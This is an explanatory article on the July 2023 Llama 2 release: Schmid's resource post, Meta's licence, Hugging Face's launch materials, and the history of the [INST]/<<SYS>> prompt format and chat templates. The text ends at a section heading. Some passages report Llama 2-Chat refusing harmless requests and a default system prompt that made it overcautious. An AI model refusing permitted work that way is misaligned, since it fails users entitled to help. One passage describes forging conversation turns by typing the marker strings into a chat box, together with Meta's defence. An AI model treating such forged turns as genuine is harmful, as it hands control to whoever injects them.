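# Philipp Schmid's "LLaMA 2 - Every Resource you need" and the Llama 2 launch at Hugging Face

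## What Meta released in July 2023, and under what licence

Philipp Schmid's *LLaMA 2 - Every Resource you need* is a short web page of links, dated 21 July 2023, for people who wanted to try, prompt, train or run Meta's Llama 2 language models. Schmid was also the first-named author of the launch article at Hugging Face, a company that hosts the models for download. Meta left outsiders to explain much of the models' everyday use, so a post like this shows what newcomers could learn in the first week and what they had to look for elsewhere.

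A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters, also called weights, are adjustable numbers set during training. A model has open weights when anyone who accepts the licence can download them, whether or not that licence counts as open source. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. SiliconANGLE's *Meta introduces Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open-source AI model* equates 128,000 tokens with about 96,000 words. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. A base model has learnt only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. A chat model is a base model trained further to answer as an assistant.

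### The models

Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on 18 July, with Microsoft as its preferred partner and Amazon Web Services and Hugging Face among the other providers. It released a base model and a chat model, Llama 2-Chat, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The accompanying paper, *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), also reports results for a 34-billion-parameter version, which Meta held back for lack of time to red-team it (deliberately attack it to find failures).

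Meta trained every size on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, about 90% of it English, up from 1.4 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 1 models. The context window doubled to 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Of the released sizes, only the 70-billion-parameter model uses grouped-query attention, which makes a large model cheaper to run. When a model generates text, many parallel units called attention heads compare the newest token with all the earlier ones, using two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that the model keeps in memory for each earlier token. Ordinarily each head has its own keys and values, but with grouped-query attention several heads share them, which reduces the memory each conversation needs.

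Training the base models took 3.3 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's A100 chips, a little over half of it for the 70-billion-parameter model. That model scored 68.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, against 70.0 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4. It was much weaker at writing code, scoring 29.9 on the HumanEval test against GPT-4's 67.0. Schmid's description of Llama 2 as a "state-of-the-art open" model fits these results, since the 70-billion-parameter version beat every openly available model Meta compared it with but trailed the best closed one by a wide margin.

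Meta announced Llama 1 in February 2023 under a non-commercial licence and gave the weights to researchers case by case. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on BitTorrent. Meta then sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, where users had uploaded copies, and Hugging Face complied. By July, Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access to Llama 1. Hugging Face became an official distributor with Llama 2, and businesses could lawfully build on the new weights. Llama 2 was also the first Llama generation to include a chat version.

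### From base model to Llama 2-Chat

Most people who tried Llama 2 in a browser were talking to Llama 2-Chat, whose training Touvron and colleagues describe at length. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model on example prompts paired with good answers. Public datasets of such examples were too uniform and too poor in quality, so Meta paid annotators to write new ones and stopped at 27,540. The training error was calculated only on the answers, not the prompts. The team then compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. They therefore decided to spend the annotation budget on having people judge answers instead of writing them.

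For those judgements an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, chose one, and recorded how much better it was on a four-step scale. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. They served to train two reward models, which are copies of the chat model with the word-predicting output replaced by a single score. One scored helpfulness and the other safety, because the two aims can conflict: clear instructions for making a bomb are helpful and unsafe. Each reward model learnt by reducing the quantity

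−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m )

Here r is the score, x the prompt, y_c the answer the annotator chose and y_r the one they rejected. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The quantity falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the other's, and the margin m requires a bigger lead where the annotator saw a bigger difference. On held-out comparisons from their own domains, the resulting models scored the chosen answer higher only about 64% of the time, though the safety model reached 94% on pairs where the annotator had called one answer significantly better.

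Using the reward models, Meta improved the chat model over five successive versions. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best, and the chat model was trained on those. Meta also trained the smaller chat models on the large model's selected answers. At first, Meta used only samples from the previous version, and the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this.

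After the fourth version Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model in small steps towards answers with higher reward. The reward being maximized was

R = R_c − β · D_KL

where R_c is the combined score. The safety score took precedence if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score fell below 0.15; otherwise the helpfulness score applied. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. Without such a penalty a model can learn to win high scores from the reward model with answers that people dislike.

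Meta did safety work at all of these stages. Annotators wrote hostile prompts with safe replies, and later compared the model's replies to such prompts. Meta also generated answers with a safety instruction before the prompt, kept only those that the safety reward model preferred, and trained the model to give the same answers without the instruction. More than 350 people took part in red-teaming. Over several rounds, the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating answer from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

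Users soon noticed that safety training had made Llama 2-Chat refuse some harmless requests. It wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's ordinary helpfulness tests, but did so much more often on 210 prompts that merely looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Touvron and colleagues concede that in some instances "our safety tuning goes too far". Raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter chat model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and called 31.5% ties, which puts the two roughly level. This comparison should be read with caution, because Meta ran the evaluation itself and the prompts included no coding or reasoning.

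The base models have none of this protection. Meta deliberately left toxic text in the training data, partly so that the models could learn to recognize hate speech, and it told developers to do substantial safety tuning before deploying the base models. On a standard test of toxic output, the 70-billion-parameter base model gave toxic answers 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for its chat version.

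### The licence

Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the models. It does not distinguish between research and business, so commercial use is allowed by default. Anyone who redistributes the models must include the agreement and an attribution notice. Meta can end the licence if a user breaches any term, and the user must then delete the models. The licence also ends for anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama 2 or its outputs infringe their intellectual property.

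Three further conditions set the Llama 2 licence apart from an ordinary software licence. The first applies to any company that, together with its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. Such a company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse, and has no rights under the agreement until Meta grants one. Fortune (2023) worked out on launch day that the month was June 2023. As the clause is worded, a start-up that passed 700 million users in 2025 would therefore keep its rights to Llama 2. Fortune read the clause as a move to lock out rivals and found it at odds with the generous tone of the announcement.

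A second condition affects much smaller firms. It prohibits using the models or their output to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 itself and models derived from it. By 2023 developers commonly used a strong model to generate training examples for a weaker one, and Meta had done much the same when it trained the small chat models on the large one's answers. The licence let developers do this within the Llama 2 family, but they could not use Llama 2-Chat to generate examples for a rival open model such as Falcon.

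The licence also incorporates Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policy prohibits unlawful uses and many dangerous ones, such as military applications, weapons, controlled substances and the operation of critical infrastructure. It also forbids deception, including spam, disinformation and passing off the model's text as a person's. Developers must tell end users about any known dangers of their system.

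### The dispute over "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 open source throughout its announcement. It argued mainly that access would let start-ups and researchers work with a model they could never have paid to train. Meta also argued that openness was safer, because thousands of outside developers would stress-test the models and find problems that its own teams could then fix. In the paper, Meta added that companies that download a finished model need not spend the money and energy to train a similar one.

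The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, objected to Meta calling the licence open source. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it says the user threshold breaches point 5 of the definition, which bars discrimination against persons or groups, and the acceptable use policy breaches point 6, which bars discrimination against fields of endeavour. The organization accepts that Meta may want to keep its model from competitors, but says that doing so means the licence is not open source. It opposes limits on use because nobody can know in advance which uses will prove valuable. Work on controlled substances or critical infrastructure, for example, might benefit society greatly. It adds that even a requirement to obey the law causes problems where laws conflict or are unjust.

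The two sides were largely answering different questions. Meta's claims about access could all be true of a licence that fails the definition, and the Initiative itself welcomed the wider access. But the licence almost certainly does fail the definition, because its text excludes a class of users and a list of purposes. Meta no longer argues the point on its support pages. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by describing "a bespoke commercial license", without using the term "open source".

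### Later licences, and Schmid's summary

Llama 3's licence, released in April 2024, kept the ban on training other models with Llama's output. Llama 3.1's licence dropped it three months later, as shown in Mitchell's (2024) marked-up comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. The developer and blogger Simon Willison was "really pleased" by the change. A naming rule replaced the ban. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output must begin its name with "Llama", and products that contain a Llama model must display "Built with Llama". The 700 million threshold, measured at each version's release date, remains in Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*.

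The terms became stricter in one respect from Llama 3.2 onwards, when the use policies began to withhold rights to the multimodal models, those that take images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. In the Llama 4 policy, as ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces it, the restriction applies only to the multimodal models and exempts end users of products built on them. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* therefore overstates the restriction when it describes it as excluding anyone in the EU from using the model. Meta's newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, has a standard Apache 2.0 licence instead, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calls "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

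In the resource post, Schmid calls Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, describes its licence as "commercially-permissive", and lists "Allows commercial use" among the improvements over Llama 1. The post does not mention the user threshold, the limit on outputs or the acceptable use policy. Schmid writes "open" and "openly available", and the disputed term "open source" appears only in a quotation from Meta.

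The summary was accurate for most readers, since hardly any company has 700 million users. Omitting the output clause was more serious. The post links to guides for training your own models, and a reader who used Llama 2-Chat to write training data for a different model would have broken the licence while believing it permissive. The full terms were not hard to find, though, since anyone who followed the links to Meta's download page on Hugging Face had to accept them before getting the weights.

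## Hugging Face's launch materials and Schmid's resource post

Anyone who accepted Meta's licence still needed software to run the models and instructions for using it, and Hugging Face supplied both on launch day. The company runs the Hub, a website where each model has a page with its files, its licence and a description called a model card. It also maintains free programming libraries. The best known, transformers, lets a developer load a model from the Hub in a few lines of Python. Spaces, another part of the site, hosts demonstrations that visitors can try in a browser. Omar Sanseviero, who worked on Spaces and co-wrote the launch post, reports that it grew from 500 demonstrations to more than 400,000 in two years. Hugging Face also sells services, including Inference Endpoints, which runs a model the customer chooses on rented processors.

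Schmid created Inference Endpoints. He had earlier designed machine learning systems for insurers and financial technology firms, and he joined Google DeepMind in 2025, where he works on developer relations. In 2023 he was a Technical Lead at Hugging Face and led the technical side of its partnerships with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure cloud, so explaining how to run open models on commercial clouds was an important part of his job. He filled his personal site with similar material. On 18 July, the day of the launch, he published a guide there to fine-tuning Llama 2 on Amazon SageMaker, the AWS service for training and running models.

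### The launch post

Schmid, Sanseviero, Pedro Cuenca and Lewis Tunstall (2023) announced Hugging Face's support for the models in *Llama 2 is here - get it on Hugging Face*. The Hub offered 12 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters. The six models (base and chat, in three sizes) each came in Meta's original file format and in the one that transformers reads.

To get the weights from the Hub, a user had to fill in two forms, one on Meta's website and one on the model's Hub page. According to the launch post, access would follow a few hours later. Meta said it could take one to two days and required the same email address on both forms. Meta also emailed approved applicants a link to download the weights without using the Hub, which expired after 24 hours or a certain number of downloads.

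Version 4.31 of transformers could load Llama 2 and work with Hugging Face's existing tools for training, compressing and exporting models. Schmid and colleagues gave a short example program that loads the 7-billion-parameter chat model and asks it for television shows similar to "Breaking Bad" and "Band of Brothers". The program sends the question as bare text, without the marker strings that Meta had placed around users' messages in training, so the example taught readers to prompt the model differently from how it was trained. The example still worked, with the model writing "Answer:" and then recommending "The Sopranos" and "The Wire".

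The launch post recommended Text Generation Inference (TGI), Hugging Face's server software, for services with many users. TGI processes several users' requests together and adds new ones as others finish. It sends each token as soon as the model produces it and can split a large model across several processors.

Hugging Face suggested one Nvidia A10G processor for the 7-billion-parameter model, one A100, a larger Nvidia processor, for the 13-billion model and eight A100s for the 70-billion model. Memory accounts for much of the difference. At two bytes per parameter, the precision used in the sample program, the three models take up about 14, 26 and 140 gigabytes before they process any text. An A10G has 24 gigabytes and the largest A100 has 80, so the 70-billion model needs more than one processor. Inference Endpoints customers who lacked the quota for A100s had to request it from Hugging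 Face by email.

Training usually takes much more memory than running a model, yet the launch post includes an example of fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia T4. The T4 is a modest processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, which people could use through Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser. The example uses QLoRA, which freezes a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter and trains only small added matrices. Compression shrinks the weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, which leaves memory for training. The user installs one library, downloads a script and runs it on a public dataset of conversations. The script can then merge the trained matrices into the model so that TGI can serve the result.

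Schmid and colleagues also listed scores from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged results on several automated tests. Llama 2 scored 54.32 at 7 billion parameters and 58.67 at 13 billion, and the 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 66.8. The largest Llama 1 model, with 65 billion parameters, scored 62.1, and Falcon-40B, a rival open model, scored 61.5. The fairest comparison is between the two 7-billion-parameter base models, where Llama 2 gained 4.6 points over Llama 1's 49.71. The comparison among the largest models is looser because it sets a chat model against base models; Hugging Face was still testing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. The scores date from July 2023 and don't show how Llama 2 compares with later models.

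Hugging Face revised the launch post after publishing it. The sample code in an early Japanese summary, *HuggingFace での Llama 2 の使い方* ("How to use Llama 2 with Hugging Face"), fetches the models from an account named "llamaste" and fine-tunes them with a script written for Llama 2. By the time Matrix Yao, an engineer at Intel, translated the post into Chinese, the account was "meta-llama" and a general-purpose training script had replaced the first one. Yao's translation has no section on how to prompt the chat model. Other people later linked to such a section in the English post, so Hugging Face almost certainly added it afterwards.

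### What Schmid explained in the resource post

Schmid also changed the resource post after its date of 21 July, since it links to a guide he published on 26 July. Another link, to instructions for deploying the 70-billion-parameter model on SageMaker, probably leads to *Deploy Llama 2 7B/13B/70B on Amazon SageMaker*, which he published on 7 August. The surviving page therefore differs from what readers saw in the first week, and it is unclear what else he added or rewrote.

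The resource post takes a few minutes to read. At the end, Schmid calls it "a high-level overview" based on what was publicly known. He explains three things in his own words and covers the rest mostly with links.

The first summarizes the models' sizes, training data, context window and attention method. The facts are right but compressed. For example, Schmid notes that the context window "can be expanded" without explaining how. The launch post names a method, rotary position embedding scaling, which adjusts how a model encodes each token's position so that it can handle longer texts than it was trained on. Schmid also writes that Meta trained the chat models on more than a million human annotations, though strictly speaking, Meta used those annotations to train the reward models.

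Schmid then briefly outlines how Meta made Llama 2-Chat, starting with supervised fine-tuning and moving on to repeated rounds of improvement with human feedback, for which he names rejection sampling and PPO as the methods. He does not define either term, so a beginner would have needed the linked paper to follow him. He usefully adds that Meta released only the fifth and last version of the chat models. Outsiders could not download the earlier versions to see what each stage of training had changed.

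The prompt template is the most practical of the three. Schmid writes that "Meta didn't choose the simplest prompt" and gives the full template with its markers twice, once for a single question and once for a conversation with several turns. Readers could copy either one and add their own text. The version of the launch post that Yao translated lacked the template. If the resource post included it from the start, Schmid's personal page may for a time have been more helpful on this point than his employer's announcement.

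### What he only linked to

Schmid lists three places to try the models without installing anything, with a line on each. HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat service, ran the 70-billion-parameter model, and Spaces had all three sizes. Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, offered the two smaller ones.

Schmid gives no performance figures. He attributes to Meta the claim that Llama 2 "outperforms other open source language models on many external benchmarks" and refers readers elsewhere for details. The quotation compares Llama 2 only with other open models, so anyone who read no further would not have learnt how far it trailed GPT-4.

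The fine-tuning section has a sentence or two and five links. Two lead to Schmid's own guides, one to Meta's example code, one to instructions for training with a small number of added parameters, and one to a tutorial for fine-tuning on a local machine. The three deployment links cover TGI with Inference Endpoints, SageMaker, and a Mac with an Apple-designed processor. Schmid also names llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and mentions Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but links to no guide for either cloud.

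This selection reflects Schmid's job. He had created Inference Endpoints and worked on the AWS partnership, and both feature in the short list of deployment guides. Readers with a Google or Azure account got much less help, but he also included two ways of working on one's own computer, which earned Hugging Face and Amazon nothing. The post is best read as one practitioner's selection, and he had a commercial interest in some of the items. It is too short to cover every resource, despite its title.

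Schmid takes no position on AI safety or governance. He does not discuss whether Meta should have released the weights, and he leaves out the red-teaming and the separate safety reward model that take up much of Meta's paper. He links to a more opinionated essay from the newsletter Interconnects, *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM*, which welcomes the release at a time when, in its view, companies share little research and "regulatory capture" is at a peak. Schmid presents the essay as an explanation of the model and does not comment on its politics.

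This omission is unremarkable in a list of technical links, but it matters most in the part on fine-tuning. The launch post's example trains a base model on a general set of conversations. Someone who followed such an example and then a deployment guide could put a model into service without any of Llama 2-Chat's safety training. Schmid does not mention Meta's warning about this.

### Evidence that others used it

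There is little evidence that Schmid's post became a common reference for Llama 2, even though he co-wrote the official announcement. The clearest trace is an entry in a list of Llama 2 links that a user named MIBlue119 keeps on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama-resources*, an automatic index of that list, includes "LLaMA2-Every Resource you need" among roughly a hundred items, and this is almost certainly Schmid's post. The entry shows only that one person thought the post worth saving. The index copies whatever the list contains, so it is not a second recommendation.

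The same list includes Schmid's longer guide to instruction-tuning. The compiler describes him there as Hugging Face's "Tech Lead", which suggests that his position gave his writing more authority.

Other writers cited the launch post for the same information. *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (2024), a study of how well language models correct learners' English, links to the post's prompting section in a footnote. The researchers put their instructions in Llama 2-Chat's system prompt and the learner's sentence in the user's message, and they presented worked examples as earlier turns of the conversation. Schmid's page also sets out everything needed for this arrangement.

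LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has a component that converts a list of chat messages into the format Llama 2-Chat expects. LangChain's *EXPERIMENTAL Generic LLM wrapper to support chat model interface* also links to the launch post for that format. The link in Packt's *Further reading*, a textbook's reading list, goes to the same post. These three examples come from research, software and teaching, but they are too few to show how widely the post was used.

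Authors probably preferred the launch post because it was on an official distributor's website and, once it had a section on prompting, they could link straight to the passage they needed. A personal page of links is less natural to cite, even for someone who found the answer there. Schmid was the first-named author of both, so these citations still credit his work, though not the resource post.

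In *Prompt format*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, a user who has written code to build Llama 2 prompts addresses Schmid by his username and explains how the software should handle the markers for the beginning and end of a text. Developers evidently discussed such problems with Schmid, but the thread is no evidence that they had read his resource post.

Matching text is also little help in showing who copied from Schmid, because anyone who reproduced Meta's template correctly would have the same markers in the same order, whether they copied them from him, the launch post or Meta's code. A later account of his career, AI Engineer's *Philipp Schmid* (2026), mentions an early guide to using Hugging Face with SageMaker and his work on software for deploying models, but not the resource post.

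No research paper, course page or forum thread is known to cite the resource post. Links in footnotes and old chat messages are easy to miss, and many readers would have followed the post's links without mentioning where they found them. The post may well have had a large audience in the summer of 2023, but the available evidence better supports calling the launch post a standard reference.

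## The prompt template, the errors it caused, and what replaced it

Llama 2-Chat answered whether or not a prompt contained Meta's markers, so in July 2023 many people used the wrong format without noticing.

A chat model, like a base model, continues a single sequence of tokens, so software has to turn a conversation into one piece of text that shows who wrote what. Meta formatted every conversation the same way during chat training, and the model learnt to write the assistant's reply at a particular point in that format. If a developer uses a different format, the model has to continue text unlike its training examples. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) calls this a distribution shift and warns that it can badly damage performance.

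### Building the template

Meta's documentation describes three pairs of markers. The outermost pair, the start and end tokens, written here as {start} and {end}, encloses each user message and its reply. Each token is a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

Inside the exchange, `[INST]` and `[/INST]` (for "instruction") enclose the user's message. The reply begins after `[/INST]` and runs to the end token, with no markers of its own. `<<SYS>>` and `<</SYS>>` enclose the system prompt, which sets how the assistant should behave throughout the conversation.

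The system prompt goes inside the first user message, after `[INST]` and before the user's own words. The only line breaks Meta's code adds are one after `<<SYS>>`, one before `<</SYS>>` and two after it, which leave a blank line above the user's text. Meta told developers to reproduce the spaces and line breaks as well as the markers, and to trim spaces from the ends of each message.

Suppose a developer sets the system prompt "Answer in one sentence." A user asks for the capital of France, gets a reply, and then asks how big the city is. The code first merges the system prompt with the first question, where \n stands for a line break:

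`<<SYS>>\nAnswer in one sentence.\n<</SYS>>\n\nWhat is the capital of France?`

It then puts the instruction markers around this text, adds the model's reply, and encloses the exchange in start and end tokens. The second question gets a start token and instruction markers but no end token, because the model has yet to write the reply. The final string is:

`{start}[INST] <<SYS>>\nAnswer in one sentence.\n<</SYS>>\n\nWhat is the capital of France? [/INST] The capital of France is Paris. {end}{start}[INST] How big is it? [/INST]`

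The model continues from the last marker until it produces an end token. It keeps nothing between requests, so each time the user writes, the software resends the whole string with the latest exchange added. A long conversation eventually fills the context window. A developer who then deletes the oldest exchange also deletes the system prompt, unless the software moves that prompt into the next user message.

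The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, treats the instruction and system markers as ordinary text. A user could therefore type `[/INST]`, an invented reply and a new `[INST]` into a chat box and make the model treat the forged text as part of the conversation. Meta later advised developers to remove the marker strings from users' messages and changed its own scripts to do so.

### The confusion of July 2023

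The full template was in Meta's code from the start, but most people learnt how to prompt the model from other pages. The early launch post contained only the untagged example. Many people downloaded compressed copies of Llama 2-Chat, small enough to run on a home computer, from an uploader called TheBloke. The pages for these copies had instructions to label the text with "SYSTEM:", "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:".

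In *Prompt format*, TheBloke explains that the labels came from generation.py, the file in which Meta's code builds the prompt. The three words label the data that a programmer passes to the code. The code uses them to place the markers and then discards them, so the model never receives them. TheBloke had tried the mistaken format and found that it did "seem to work OK". Another user in the thread put the system prompt outside the instruction markers, added "User:" inside them, and still got a lively impression of the physicist Richard Feynman.

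Users worked out the correct format by reading the code. In *Chat prompt format?*, mike-ravkine first posted a version that put the system prompt and the question in separate instruction blocks. Another user replied that the two belonged in one block, said two other people had independently reached the same conclusion, and urged TheBloke to correct the page quickly because so many people were trying the models. In *Prompt format*, a user ran Meta's code on placeholder messages and printed what it sent to the tokenizer. This settled the order of the markers, and TheBloke updated the pages.

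The corrections came over several days. By 24 July, the tutorial *How to construct prompts for Llama 2 and chat with it?* (2023) had derived the full template from Meta's code. On 25 July, float-trip's *Update prompt format* (2023) proposed a correction for one of the 13-billion-parameter copies, and TheBloke accepted it the same day. Each copy had its own page, so the instructions could differ for a while. In *Prompt template wrong in the description?*, h3ndrik complained that one copy of a model had the right template while another did not.

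Some of the proposed corrections were incomplete too. The replacement text clayp proposed in *Update the prompt template to match the Meta provided Llama 2 prompt* had the instruction and system markers but left out the start and end tokens. Even Meta's documentation differs slightly from Meta's code, showing a line break between exchanges where the code adds none.

Hugging Face explained the format on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models themselves, and added a section on prompting to the launch post. The exact dates are uncertain, but the section existed by 8 September 2023, because LangChain's description of its Llama 2 component, written before an update on that date, links to it. The section may well be several weeks older. Hugging Face later recalled that in extreme cases it had "put the whole prompt format in a blog post" so that users would not miss it,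 which fits the Llama 2 section well.

### Schmid's version

Schmid's resource post is dated 21 July, four days before TheBloke accepted float-trip's correction, but he edited the page later and may have added the template then. Both of his versions have Meta's markers in the right order. He also puts the end and start tokens between exchanges, which clayp's text omitted.

Schmid is less reliable on where the template comes from. He writes that it "follows the model's training procedure, as described in the LLaMA 2 paper". The paper describes the training but not the template. It mentions a special token that separates prompts from answers, but does not print the `[INST]` or `<<SYS>>` markers or show where the line breaks go. A reader who wanted to check Schmid's version had to look in generation.py.

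Schmid's other reference was more useful. He links to "LLaMA 2 Prompt Template", which is probably the page titled *Llama 2 Prompt Template*. Its author changed Meta's code to print the prompt before it reached the tokenizer. The author missed the start and end tokens at first and added them later. The author also warns that the converted models' pages give the wrong format, and lists mike-ravkine in the acknowledgements, with the name slightly misspelt. If this is the page Schmid meant, he was sending readers to the work of the users who had worked out the format.

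The template printed on Schmid's page could still mislead readers, because the start and end tokens look like text to copy along with everything else. As a user told him in *Prompt format*, Meta's code adds them as token numbers instead of writing them into the prompt. Some programs convert the printed form into the right token, but others split it into meaningless characters. Some programs also add a start token automatically, so a copied one becomes a duplicate. The harm was probably small in simple cases, since mike-ravkine got the same output with and without the opening token.

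People also applied the template to models that had not been trained with it. In *Prompt format support*, a user asked why a converted model ignored the chat format, and learnt that it was a base model, which Meta had trained without any markers. In *Kindly, please help me understand the conversation template format*, another user wondered whether models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 2 added their own format on top of Meta's. They generally did not, since most started from the base model and their makers could choose any format. A comment in *Source code for torchtune.models.llama2._prompt_template*, from the widely used machine learning project PyTorch, adds to the confusion by describing the tags as "used in Llama2 pre-training", when they were used in the later chat training.

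### The default system prompt

If a developer supplied no system prompt, Meta's original code inserted one. This default prompt begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and tells the model to be as helpful as possible while being safe. It forbids harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content and calls for socially unbiased and positive answers. Its last two sentences tell the model to explain what is wrong with a question that makes no sense, and not to give false information when it does not know the answer.

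The wording could disrupt an ordinary conversation. *How to construct prompts for Llama 2 and chat with it?* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model answered "Hello, how are you?" with a paragraph that repeated most of these instructions. mike-ravkine complained that the chat model refused requests for the slightest reason. After mike-ravkine deleted only the safety sentences, the model objected a little and then answered a safer version of the question.

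Developers could replace the default system prompt or leave it out, because the template works without a system block. In that case, the user's words directly follow `[INST]`. Leaving the prompt out did not remove the model's safety training, which is part of the weights. The default prompt repeated much of what the model had learned in that training, which may help explain the excessive caution.

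After users complained, Meta recommended removing the default system prompt to reduce false refusals, which it said could result from "overly broad instructions to be cautious". It kept the text as an example for people who wanted to experiment and continued to suggest separate filters for unsafe inputs and outputs.

This also bears on the paper's false-refusal rate of about 0.05%. *llama we doing this again*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that such a low rate is "absurd", and a reply that Meta claimed it only for its helpfulness data. Meta's later notice still makes users' complaints more credible, because anyone who ran the original code without their own system prompt got the extra caution by default.

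### Chat templates

On 3 October 2023 Hugging Face announced chat templates, short programs saved with a model's tokenizer that apply the model's prompt format automatically. Until then, transformers had applied one built-in format to every Llama-type model. That format suited Llama 2-Chat but was wrong for the many models that other people had fine-tuned from the base model with their own formats.

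Hugging Face made the change mainly because a wrong format is a "silent error". The program does not crash or print a warning, but the answers get worse and the developer has no obvious clue to the cause. The tutorial of 24 July happens to show how hard this is to spot. It compares Llama 2-Chat's answers to a question about how to make pizza, asked first as bare text and then with the template. The bare question produced a sensible recipe that allowed for shop-bought dough. The formatted one produced a friendlier answer with measured quantities for making the dough. One question cannot show how much the template helps in general, but someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

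The developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role ("system", "user" or "assistant") and its text. The template is written in Jinja, a small language for filling in text, and goes through the list in order. For Llama 2-Chat, it first moves any system message to the front of the first user message and puts system markers around it. For each user message, it writes the start token, then the text between instruction markers. For each assistant reply, it writes the text, then the end token. In the Paris example, this produces the same string as before without the developer typing any markers.

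Hugging Face considered a simpler system in which each role had a fixed prefix and suffix, but several models needed awkward workarounds. Llama 2-Chat, for example, must have its system prompt placed inside another message. A single standard format would have been simpler still, but by October developers had already trained important models with very different formats. Changing the text sent to those models would have caused the error Hugging Face wanted to prevent. For new models, Hugging Face recommended ChatML, a format created by OpenAI.

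For transformers users, chat templates replaced the two strings printed in the resource post and the conversion functions that users had been writing and posting in discussion threads. People who sent plain text to a server still needed the markers. In *Formatting Inference API call for LLama 2*, a user cites the launch post for the official format and shares working code. The code appears to use the opening system marker twice, without the slash that should distinguish the closing one, and it has no line breaks, but the user was satisfied with the result.

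### Templates in 2025 and 2026

Starting with Llama 3, Meta replaced the `[INST]` format with one that puts a header naming the role before every message, so the system prompt is a separate message. In *Llama 3 prompt formats* (2024), Simon Willison, who had often found documentation of prompt formats thin, called Meta's new documentation the clearest he had seen.

Formats still vary, but software now handles most of the formatting. Hugging Face's current documentation, *Chat templates*, says that chat models come with templates and that nobody needs to memorize the formats. LiteLLM's *Prompt Formatting* describes a library that sends the same list of messages to many companies' models. Where a service accepts only plain text, the library can use the template stored on Hugging Face's Hub. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a study of generating training data efficiently, used five models that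 each required a different format, including Mistral's bracketed style. Its method stops poor answers before the model finishes them, and a malformed prompt could cause the method to stop a good answer or let a bad one continue.

The automatic approach fails if nobody supplies a template. Ollama, a program for running models locally, passes a user's text unchanged to an imported model unless the person importing it adds a template. This suits a base model, but a chat model then receives an untagged prompt like the one in the early launch post.

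Templates have also become more complicated, which creates new opportunities for mistakes. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes the template for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It can switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and it removes old reasoning from the conversation while keeping what the model needs for its current task. It also fixes a flaw in how earlier templates handled requests to use outside tools. Those templates converted the details of a request into a standard data format even when the details were already in that format, which could add a second layer of quotation marks and escape characters.

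Prompts can also still end up with two start tokens. This happens when a developer uses a template to write out the prompt as text and then passes that text to a tokenizer that adds its own start token. Hugging Face warns that the duplicate harms performance. It is safer to format and tokenize the prompt in a single call.

Recent measurements suggest that the right format often matters a great deal. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested models on screening job applications, with and without their chat templates. The template raised the study's validity score from 0.622 to 0.781 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and from 0.287 to 0.576 for a small model from Google's Gemma family. But it also raised the rate at which Gemma changed its decisions when only the presentation of an application changed, from 0.363 to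 0.456.

The chat template does not always help. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding it lowered accuracy on all six models tested, with 200 mathematics questions for each. Every prompt contained a worked example, which a model can imitate by continuing the text, so the template's markers may have been less useful. For an unfamiliar task, a developer still has good reason to start with the model's own template and then test whether leaving it out works better.

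## Schmid's fine-tuning and deployment guides, and how they aged

Schmid avoided the template problem in his training guides by starting from base models, which have no chat format to match. He published two of these guides for Llama 2, on July 18 and July 26, 2023. Both use QLoRA, as does the fine-tuning example in the launch post.

### How QLoRA works

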